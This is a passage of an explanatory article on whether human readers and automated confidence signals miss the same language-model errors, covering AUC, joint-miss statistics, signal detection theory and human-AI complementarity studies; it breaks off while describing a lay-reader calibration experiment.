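# Whether people and automated checks miss the same language model errors

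## The two kinds of detection and how their overlap is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give wrong answers. There are two broad ways to catch them. A person can read an answer and reject it, or software can compute an automated confidence signal, which is a score that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Software computes this score without knowing the correct answer. Developers use these signals to decide which answers go straight to the user and which need a closer look.

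People and automated checks both often miss errors. If the wrong answers that people accept are mostly ones that also get high automated scores, using both checks catches few more errors than using one. Two mediocre checks can together catch most errors if they miss different ones.

### One wrong answer and the checks on it

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. The model wrongly answered that it holds back the mTOR pathway, a signalling chain that controls cell growth, by inhibiting two protein complexes, mTORC1 and mTORC2. STARD10 actually carries lipids.

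A reader without training in biochemistry has little basis for questioning the sentence. It is fluent, the two complexes exist, and the wording shows no sign of doubt. A specialist in lipid transport would probably reject it at once.

The automated check that needs the least computation uses probabilities the model already computes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Token probability is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the chosen option letter. A sentence has many tokens, so the check has to combine their probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.32. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a common alternative is the geometric mean, here 0.75. Another is the minimum, here 0.5. *The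 First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses only the first token that carries content. It takes the 100 most probable candidates for that token, computes the entropy H of that list (a measure of spread, zero when one candidate has all the probability), and scores the answer as 1 − H/ln 100.

An entropy that Farquhar and colleagues computed from token probabilities did flag the STARD10 answer. It also flagged a correct answer about the construction industry, because the model spread its probability over several wordings of the same fact.

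Sampling consistency is measured by asking the model the same question several times with randomness on and counting how often the original answer comes back, so it needs no probabilities. The paper shows three of the repeats for STARD10, which were about the cell's internal scaffolding, an enzyme in the formation of sex cells, and the breakdown of fat in the liver. None matches the original mTOR answer, so the score on those three repeats is zero.

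A crude count of matching strings would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy gets round this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning first. Two answers go into the same group if each logically implies the other, which a second language model decides. If P(c) is the share of samples in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Ten samples with one meaning give an entropy of 0, and a split of eight and two gives 0.50. Three samples with three meanings, as with STARD10, give ln 3, or 1.10, the highest value three samples can reach. The standard version weights each sample by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that plain counting works about as well. High entropy means low confidence, so Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, convert it to a confidence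 score by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. The grouping step can also go wrong. LLaMA correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998, but some repeats gave only the year. The software put these in a separate group, so the correct answer was marked as suspect.

A probe uses a language model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes at every layer and token as it processes text, to predict whether an answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) take this list h at one layer and one token and fit a linear classifier to it, learning a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates correct from wrong answers. Fitting the weights takes at least a few hundred answers with known verdicts. The choice of token makes a large difference. In a sentence saying that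 the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, the useful position is "Hartford", not the full stop. On trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer itself raised its AUC (a measure of accuracy explained below) from 0.71 to 0.85. The published STARD10 example has verdicts for the two entropy measures only, so we don't know how a probe would have judged it. The result would depend heavily on the training questions, since Orgad and colleagues found that probes carry over poorly from one kind of task to another.

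In another family of signals, the model evaluates its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) prompts the model to label its own proposed answer to a question as (A) true or (B) false, and uses the probability of option (A), called P(True), as the signal. In a variant, the prompt first lists five answers that the model sampled for the same question. This helped clearly on short answers and less on long ones. A simpler method, stated confidence, has the model give a number from 0 to 100.

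### Thresholds, misses and AUC

To turn any of these scores into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, accept the answers that score above it and flag the rest. A wrong answer that is accepted is a miss, and a correct answer that is flagged is a false alarm. Wrong answers with high scores are confident errors, which a signal misses at any sensible threshold.

Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, and a check flags every answer below a threshold. A threshold of 0.35 misses the wrong answer at 0.7 and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 0.75 catches both wrong answers but also flags the correct answer at 0.4. Any signal that scores some wrong answers above correct ones has this trade-off between misses and false alarms.

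AUC ("area under the curve", often written AUROC) measures how well the scores rank answers, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The five answers above make six correct-wrong pairs, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

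A good AUC is different from good calibration, which means that answers with a score of 0.6, for example, are right 60% of the time. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out that a model which is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. They also simulated how many correct answers are lost when scores with middling AUCs are used to filter out errors. Reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers at an AUC of 0.71, and about 28% at an AUC of 0.85.

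### How well the signals now do

From the literature, Yona and colleagues put the usual AUC on realistic factual questions at roughly 0.70 to 0.85. That seems a fair summary of the middle of the field, though results differ a lot by model and by signal. Chauhan and colleagues ran many signals on the same 1,000 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA:

| Signal | AUC, Gemini 2.5 Pro | AUC, GPT-4o |
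|---|---|---|
| Token probability (product) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Sampling consistency (exact match) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Best trained combination of signals | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Token probability works well for one model but is nearly useless for the other. The ranking of the methods also changes across subjects. On a set of mathematics problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) reached 0.86 and semantic entropy only 0.58.

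Stated confidence is usually among the weaker signals. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected it from 33 models on a multiple-choice exam and found AUCs from 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70 on factual recall questions. A model's AUC can also vary widely by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied and professional questions and 0.49, no better than guessing, on natural science.

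Some results fall outside the band. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports 0.67 to 0.77 for P(True), depending on the model, and values around chance for an entropy computed from token probabilities. At the high end, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports 0.88 for an extra output layer that learns to predict correctness from labelled answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got 0.96 and 0.94 from the stated confidence of two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. But they used 99 questions, on which the models made nine and eight errors. These two figures deserve little weight for now, because one more error at top confidence would have lowered the 0.96 to about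 0.86.

### Counting the overlap

To compare a person with a signal, set the correct answers aside and look only at the wrong ones. Each wrong answer then falls into one of four cells. Take 200 wrong answers, of which readers accept 60% and the signal accepts 40%, and suppose for the moment that the two sets of misses are independent:

| | Signal accepts (miss) | Signal flags (catch) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
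| Reader accepts (miss) | 48 joint misses | 72 caught by the signal only | 120 |
| Reader rejects (catch) | 32 caught by the reader only | 48 caught by both | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 48 joint misses are the wrong answers that both the reader and the signal accept. This number assumes that the two miss errors independently. The signal accepts 40% of all wrong answers, so under independence it also accepts 40% of the 120 that the reader accepts. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the number is higher.

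An exact formula connects these quantities. Write p₁ for the reader's miss rate, p₂ for the signal's miss rate and r for the error correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how far the two judges' misses fall on the same answers. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each wrong answer gets a 1 for a judge who misses it and a 0 for a judge who catches it. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two marks. Subtracting p₁p₂ from it leaves the covariance, which equals r times the product of the two standard deviations. A 0-or-1 variable with mean p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the identity to pairs of language models that judge the same claims, but it also holds when one or both judges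 are people.

In the example, both square roots are 0.49 and their product is 0.24. With r = 0.3, close to the value Gorbett and colleagues measured between models, the joint miss rate is 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.312, or about 62 of the 200 answers.

The miss rates also limit what the overlap can be. Joint misses cannot outnumber the misses of the better judge, and if the two miss rates add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

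max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If one method misses 60% of 200 errors and the other misses 40%, the share missed by both can be anywhere from 0 to 40%, or 0 to 80 errors.

| Error correlation | Joint misses | Reader's 120 misses that the signal catches | Wrong answers caught by at least one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 120 | 200 |
| 0 | 48 | 72 | 152 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 58 | 138 |
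| 0.67 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

In the bottom row of the table, the reader adds nothing to the 120 answers the signal catches alone. The signal still adds to what the reader catches, because it misses fewer answers. The correlation reaches only 0.67 because two judges with different miss rates cannot miss exactly the same answers. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be close to the maximum for one pair of judges and far below it for another.

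### Why two AUC figures do not give the overlap

Published AUCs provide almost no information about how much the misses of readers and a signal overlap, even when both judge the same items. AUC depends only on how one judge's scores for wrong answers compare with the same judge's scores for correct answers. For example, if readers have an AUC of 0.70 and a signal has one of 0.80, rearranging the signal's scores among the wrong answers leaves its AUC at 0.80 but can completely change its overlap with the readers.

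A reader and an automated signal can miss the same errors or different ones without any change in either AUC. Suppose a reader's confidence in four wrong answers is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the signal gives them the same scores in the same order, then at a threshold of 0.5 both miss the first two answers. If the signal gives the scores in reverse order, it misses the last two, and the reader and the signal have no misses in common.

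Real signals have blind spots of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on trivia questions with one Llama model. Its AUC was 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.52 for errors that the model repeated every time. A single AUC for all errors averages over the two. No AUC for readers could show whether they share that blind spot.

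The other difficulty is that checks with the same AUC can miss different numbers of errors at the same threshold. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compares two models, Mercury Decide and Clef, whose token probabilities have the same AUC, 0.865, on 1,273 questions. At a threshold of 0.90, 77 of Mercury Decide's wrong answers get through, compared with 28 of Clef's. Part of the gap may come from different numbers of errors overall, but Mercury Decide also has more answers above the threshold, 1,042 against 832.

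Changing a threshold also changes the number of joint misses. If the operator in the 200-answer example makes the signal stricter, so that it misses 20% instead of 40%, the upper limit drops from 80 joint misses to 40 and the independent figure from 48 to 24, but false alarms increase. Gorbett and colleagues cut joint misses from 30.2% to 13.3% of false claims by making their models less likely to answer yes. Readers have thresholds too, even if unwritten, and a reader who expects errors will flag more answers.

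The error correlation r between two judges depends on their thresholds. If a reader and a signal both give their highest scores to the same 20 of 200 wrong answers, and their scores are otherwise unrelated, then with strict thresholds each misses only those 20, and r is 1. With lax thresholds, each also misses half of the other 180. Each judge then misses 110 answers, 65 of which both miss, and r falls to 0.09. Rewording a question can have the same effect as moving a threshold. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question that asks a model for its confidence, leaving the answers unchanged, the confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a fixed threshold of 0.8.

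How much we can learn about overlap therefore depends on what a study recorded. If it recorded both verdicts for every wrong answer, we can count the joint misses. If it recorded only the two miss rates for the same wrong answers, we can calculate Fréchet bounds on the joint miss rate, but these are often wide. Adding the correlation between misses narrows the bounds to a single number, but only if it comes from the same items and thresholds as the miss rates. A correlation between raw scores can't be used this way. For example, Gabriel and Wang report a correlation of 0.67 between first-token confidence and agreement among samples, but it covers correct answers as well as wrong ones. Any two signals that both tend to score correct answers higher will correlate on such a mixture, even if their misses are unrelated.

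## When two imperfect judges beat the better one: the noisy image experiment and its theory

Counting joint misses requires a threshold for each judge. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, avoids thresholds by working with the scores themselves. It gives the accuracy of the best possible combination of two judges. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, used it to calculate how well a group would do if it gave each member's opinion the best possible weight. Their mathematics applies equally when one member is a reader and the other is an automated confidence signal.

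### The best a pair can do

Suppose two judges score the same answers. For each judge, correct answers get higher scores on average than wrong ones, and the scores spread around both averages in bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the judge's d-prime, or d for short. Under these assumptions it determines the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

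Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to d = 0.95, and an AUC of 0.59 to d = 0.32.

Now let r be the correlation between the two judges' scores among answers of the same kind, correct or wrong, since mixing the kinds would inflate it. If x₁ and x₂ are the scores in standard deviations, judge 1's score predicts an amount r x₁ of judge 2's. Subtracting it leaves x₂ − r x₁, the part of judge 2's score that is new. On average this part is higher by d₂ − r d₁ for correct answers than for wrong ones, and its variance is 1 − r². Squared d-primes of unrelated scores add up, so the best combination has

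d² = d₁² + (d₂ − r d₁)² / (1 − r²) = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

Sorkin and Dai's equation covers groups of any size. *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) gives it in a form that reduces to this one when the group has two members.

The new part is useless when r equals the ratio of the smaller d-prime to the larger (d₂ = r d₁). The weaker judge then adds nothing to the stronger one, even if its scores would be useful on their own. If r is higher than this ratio, the new part is higher on average for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the best rule gives the weaker judge a negative weight. The weaker judge's score consists largely of noise that also affects the stronger judge's score, so subtracting some of it cancels noise.

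The table gives the AUC of the best combination for two pairs of judges.

| Score correlation r | AUCs of 0.75 and 0.75 | AUCs of 0.75 and 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A second judge as good as the first raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83 if the two are independent, and to 0.79 if their scores correlate at 0.4. In the right-hand column, the second judge has an AUC of only 0.59, which is about what lay readers achieved on chatbot answers in a study covered in the next section. This column is therefore closer to the case of a reader helping a signal. The weaker judge raises the AUC only to 0.76 even if independent, and adds nothing at a correlation of 0.34. The 0.78 in the bottom row comes from giving the weaker judge a negative weight. To get it, someone would have to mark answers down because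 readers liked them, and know r and both d-primes well enough to be sure that this helps.

All these figures are upper limits, because they assume the best weights. If the two standardised scores are simply averaged, judges with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.59 reach a combined AUC of 0.74 when they are independent and 0.71 when their correlation is 0.34. In both cases it would be better to use the stronger judge alone.

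Hays tested how close people come to the ceiling. Eight students saw screens with nine gauges for about a third of a second and had to decide whether the readings came from a distribution with an average of 5 or one with an average of 4. They did this alone and then in groups, which talked before a randomly chosen member answered. As the theory predicts, groups did better as they grew and worse when Hays made the members' readings correlate. Pairs came fairly close to the ceiling, but larger groups fell further short of it. Groups gave more weight to members with more reliable gauges. However, Sorkin (2002) reports in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* that team members sometimes weighted sources poorly when the sources differed in correlation, expertise or bias.

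The error correlation between misses is lower than the score correlation r, because turning scores into verdicts discards information. If two judges each miss half of the wrong answers and their scores have a correlation of 0.4, about 32% of the wrong answers are missed by both, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. The error correlation is therefore only 0.26.

The formula also assumes bell curves, but token probabilities bunch up near 1. Stretching the scale can spread them out without changing the AUC, but correct and wrong answers may still differ in spread or in r. For real signals, the formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the gain that isn't reliable to the second decimal place.

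### People and classifiers on 4,800 noisy images

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated the correlation for people and machines that labelled the same pictures. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and distorted each at four strengths to make 4,800 images. 145 participants gave 28,997 labels, at least six per image, and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. The machines were five neural networks for image classification from the 2010s. The team retrained each network on noisy images to four different degrees, so that some versions were much less accurate than people and others more accurate.

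In this task a judge names the object instead of accepting or rejecting someone else's answer, so in the model the person and the machine each have a hidden score for each of the 16 labels on every image. For the true label, the two scores come from a bivariate normal distribution, a pair of bell curves with a correlation ρ between them. For the other 15 labels, they come from a distribution with lower averages but the same spread and the same ρ.

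The machine outputs a probability for every label, which reveals its scores, but a person gives only one label and one rating. The model assumes that both depend on the person's hidden scores. The participant picks the label with the highest score, with some randomness, and cut-offs estimated from the data turn that score into a low, medium or high rating. The team fitted the model on images with known labels and then used it to predict the labels of the remaining images. They had to use one set of parameters for all participants because the data contained few labels from any one person.

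Under this model, a pair's accuracy depends on a single number, given by the combined d-prime formula above. Here, each judge's d-prime is the gap between the true label's score and the others' scores, divided by the spread. Accuracy is the chance that the true label's combined score is higher than those of all 15 other labels.

At the lowest noise level, with networks that had gone through the noisy images once, the correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4. It was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. If all judges were equally good, the formula would predict from these correlations that adding a second person to the first raises d-prime by about 8%, and adding a machine instead raises it by about 20%.

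On one group of images, no more than one of six participants was right and all six had low confidence, but at least four of the five networks were right. On another group, all six participants were right with high confidence, and at most one network was right. Combining people and networks works on the first group because people's low confidence ratings lead the model to favor the machine's answer.

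Steyvers and colleagues measured how much the ratings contribute by removing them. The table gives the average accuracy of a person combined with one of the five networks.

| Information used in the combination | Lowest noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
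| All of these and a correction for typical mistakes with each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Machine confidence helps more than human confidence, probably in part because the machine provides 16 numbers per image and the person provides only one rating. On the noisiest images, a three-level human rating still adds five percentage points when nothing else is available.

A pair of judges nearly always needs a measure of confidence from at least one of them to outperform the better one. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, point out that a weighted vote between two judges can never beat the better one, because the judge with the heavier vote wins every disagreement. Their method combines a human label, given without a confidence rating, with the machine's probabilities. In one example, a participant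 mistook a bear for a dog. The network gave "bear" a probability of 0.78 after calibration, and the combination still gave "bear" as the answer, with a probability of 0.74. On a set of these noisy images, the network alone was wrong 11.1% of the time, people 10.0%, and the combination 6.6%.

That result meets the usual definition of complementarity, which requires the pair to be more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Steyvers and colleagues instead require the mixed pair to be more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of different machines. This is a sensible standard for someone who can use two judges and wants to know which two to choose. It is also harder to meet, because two people are usually more accurate than one.

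By this standard, mixed pairs come out ahead only when the person and the machine are about equally good. Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons, from four noise levels, four degrees of retraining and 20 pairings of networks, and found that the mixed pair did better only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy differences. Mixed pairs that included AlexNet, a low-accuracy network, did not always beat two people. To predict the band from theory, they used correlations of 0.33 between person and machine, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between machines. With these values, the formula requires the machine's d-prime to be between 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's. If the person's AUC were 0.75, the machine's would have to be between 0.70 and 0.83. If person and machine were uncorrelated, the limits would widen to 0.48 and 2.4 times, so a mixed pair with a very weak partner would still not come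 out ahead.

The experiment measured overlap directly, since people and machines judged the same images without seeing each other's answers. But it reports a correlation between hidden scores, not a count of the images both got wrong. The figure of 0.4 also can't safely be applied to chatbot answers, because two differences would tend to raise the correlation. Participants formed their own opinion of each noisy picture, whereas a reader sees the model's answer first and may find it persuasive. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, and may pick up people's mistaken beliefs.

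### Why difficulty alone makes misses overlap

Two judges can miss the same errors without thinking alike or influencing each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers who want very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, a majority would rarely fail at once.

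Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two teams picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², since neither affects the other. The rate of joint failure across all inputs is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the versions fail independently if and only if all inputs are equally hard.

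A reader and a signal differ more than two programmers do, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build with different methods, and showed that such diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. Each judge then has its own miss rate for every wrong answer, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

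joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two miss rates across answers

In this example, readers again miss 60% of 200 wrong answers and the signal misses 40%. This time, half of the errors are hard and half are easy, and the two judges' misses are independent within each half.

| | Missed by reader | Missed by signal | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard errors | 90 | 70 | 63 |
| 100 easy errors | 30 | 10 | 3 |
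| All 200 errors | 120 | 80 | 66 |

The reader and the signal both miss the same 66 errors, or 33%, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give 24%, or 48 errors. The error correlation is 0.38, even though their misses are independent among the hard errors and among the easy ones. Suppose instead that the errors that are hard for readers were easy for the signal, so that the reader missed 90% and the signal 10% in one half, and the reader missed 30% and the signal 70% in the other. The joint misses would drop to 9 + 21 = 30, with the same overall miss rates.

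*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because the variance of difficulty is hard to estimate for software. The model is easier to apply to readers. A researcher can show each wrong answer to many people, use the share who accept it as its difficulty for readers, and check whether the signal's scores rise with that share. One reader per answer is too few, because a single verdict also depends on that reader's skill and luck.

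Difficulty also makes any single correlation harder to interpret. The 0.4 correlation between people and image classifiers comes from images at one noise level. Pooling all four levels would probably raise it, because heavy noise makes an image harder for both. Similarly, a test set that mixes trivial and very obscure questions is likely to show more overlap between readers and signals than one with questions of similar difficulty.

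### When the more confident judge is wrong

People who work together rarely know their d-primes or the correlation between them, but they can use a simpler rule and go with whoever is more confident. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, had pairs of people look for an odd item in briefly shown displays and discuss their disagreements. Pairs with similar eyesight outperformed their better member. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, suspected that sharing confidence levels was enough, without discussion.

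To test this, Koriat had 38 people do the same kind of task alone, without ever speaking to one another, and rate their confidence in every answer. For the analysis, Koriat matched them into 19 pairs, adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident people had no advantage, and took the more confident member's answer on every item. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the answer of the most confident of three people gave 71.9%.

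Other experiments included items that most people get wrong, such as pairs of irregular lines where the shorter one looks longer. On the ordinary items in these sets, the rule of taking the more confident answer worked as before and was right 85.9% of the time, against 82.5% for the better member. On the misleading items, the rule was right only 19.9% of the time, while the better member alone was right 26.6% of the time and even the worse member 25.2%. Following the less confident person worked best on these items and was right 31.9% of the time.

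Koriat's explanation is that people feel more confident in answers that most others would also choose, so confidence is a guide to accuracy only where most people are right. In this account, a person facing a choice draws a few cues from memory or perception, and feels more confident the more those cues agree. People draw from much the same stock of cues, so if most of those cues point to the wrong answer, people who choose it will tend to have consistent cues and feel sure, while those who choose correctly will tend to have mixed cues. One of Koriat's examples is the capital of Australia. So many people think of Sydney that the more confident of two people is more likely to be wrong.

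Sampling consistency in a language model works in much the same way, with repeated answers in place of cues. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness, since it misses errors that the model repeats every time. People and semantic entropy can therefore miss the same error if people's cues and the model's training text point to the same wrong answer.

On misleading items, a judge's d-prime is in effect negative because wrong answers get the higher scores. The combined d-prime formula assumes one positive value for all items, so a good average can hide a group of items on which both judges do worse than guessing. Koriat notes that someone who can't tell misleading items from ordinary ones in advance should still follow the more confident judge if ordinary items are much more common. Systems that accept the software's confident verdicts and send the rest to a person apply a version of this rule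 that uses only the software's confidence, so no person sees the software's confident errors.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When an automated score agrees with a reader's own impression, the agreement is strong evidence only if the two could easily have disagreed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of independent agreement with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of true cases and 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%.

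The second figure assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that their verdicts correlate at 0.3, among healthy patients as well as among sick ones. Then about 0.31% of healthy patients are flagged by both judges, rather than 0.01%, and a patient with two flags has only a 15% probability of being sick, far lower than a doctor who assumed independence would believe.

Amin and colleagues build a model of people who make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Someone has to estimate an unknown quantity, and the penalty is the squared error. The world contains many small cues about it. The person has averaged some of them, and the AI has averaged others, with a share λ of the AI's cues already known to the person. The person knows how precise each source is (precision is one divided by the variance of its error) but treats the two as independent, and so counts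 the shared cues twice. If τ₀ is the precision of the person's prior knowledge, τ_H that of their own cues and τ_A that of the AI, the expected loss with AI advice is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Without overlap, the loss reduces to 1/T, the loss of someone who correctly combines three independent sources. The person alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the losses with and without advice shows that advice always helps if the person already knows less than half of the AI's cues. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse, and advice helps only when τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

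For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both be 1, so that the person alone has a loss of 0.50, and let λ be 0.67. Help from an AI with a precision of 0.3 raises the person's loss to 0.51. Help from an AI as precise as the person lowers it to 0.48, while that AI alone would have a loss of 0.50. Above a precision of about 1.1, the AI does better alone than the person does with its help. The paper defines complementarity as the assisted person beating both the person alone and the AI alone, which happens here only when the AI's precision is between 0.68 and about 1.1. If λ is above 0.75 here, no AI precision achieves complementarity.

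A person who combined the sources correctly would never do worse for seeing the advice, however good the AI became. All the harm in the model comes from double counting, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave, which the paper doesn't test on data. Real readers may also ignore advice or trust their own impression too much, which would produce other patterns. And accepting or rejecting a finished answer is not quite the same as estimating a quantity.

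The paper also argues that λ stays roughly constant as AI systems improve. If a better system draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share that people already know doesn't change. Overlap would then depend on the subject area, and better models wouldn't reduce it. The random draw is a strong assumption, though. A new model might improve mainly by using specialist sources that few readers know, in which case λ would fall.

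### Gains without knowing how good the AI is

The combined d-prime formula allows a gain at almost any correlation, provided that someone knows the correlation and both judges' strengths, but nobody knows these for a new model or a new kind of question. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study what a person can achieve without that knowledge. They assume the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can see how the AI's forecasts vary with them, because AI forecasts are easy to collect. The person knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder compare the combination only with the person alone, which is a weaker test than beating the AI as well.

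They prove that the person can be certain of improving if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The person takes the AI's forecast, subtracts the part their own forecast already predicts, and adds a small fraction of the remainder to their own forecast. Negative correlation ensures that this remainder points towards the truth, provided the AI is better than the assumed minimum.

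A gain can still be guaranteed when errors are positively correlated, but only if the correlation is below a limit that rises with the AI's minimum quality and with the person's own inaccuracy. In the version with bell curves, this limit is the familiar ratio of the AI's d-prime to the person's, calculated for the worst case the person considers possible. Above the limit, the formula gives the AI's judgment a negative weight, and a person who isn't sure the correlation is that high can't safely use either a positive or a negative weight.

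Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation on real forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. One data set was ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts of future events. In the other, people and models predicted the size of the effects in 43 social science survey experiments. Errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench and at 0.22 on the survey experiments.

The 0.96 figure probably overstates how alike people and models are. The forecasts are probabilities for yes-or-no questions, so when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely has a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the events. The survey figure is less affected by this and may be a better measure of similarity, although neither data set involves people checking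 a model's answers.

Prompting the models to disagree more with people had limited success. Across twelve combinations of prompt and task, the correlation turned negative only once, when a prompt for contrarian reasoning moved it from 0.22 to −0.34 on the survey experiments. That prompt made the model's own predictions worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.029 to 0.035, but it made them more useful in combination with human predictions. Adding them to calibrated human predictions reduced the error by about 6%, compared with about 3% under the ordinary prompt.

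## Lay readers and token probabilities on the same chatbot answers

Labelling pictures and forecasting events differ from everyday chatbot use, in which a person without special knowledge reads an answer and decides whether to believe it. The most direct comparison of such readers with an automated confidence signal comes from the group behind the noisy-image experiment. In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and compared the ratings with the model's own confidence in the same answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

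### The experiment

GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 from Google answered 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered 5,000 short-answer trivia questions. For the exam questions, the team took the probabilities that each model gave to A, B, C and D as its next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. They used the rescaled probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

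The team then selected 350 exam questions for each of the first two models, 35 on each of ten subjects, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o. It spread the questions roughly evenly over the range of model confidence instead of selecting them at random. Each model wrote an explanation of each answer.

The participants were native English speakers in the United States, and most had no expertise in the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its probabilities. They estimated the probability that the model was right and then chose an answer themselves. In all, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and another 260 read explanations that the team had the models write in a more certain or less certain tone.

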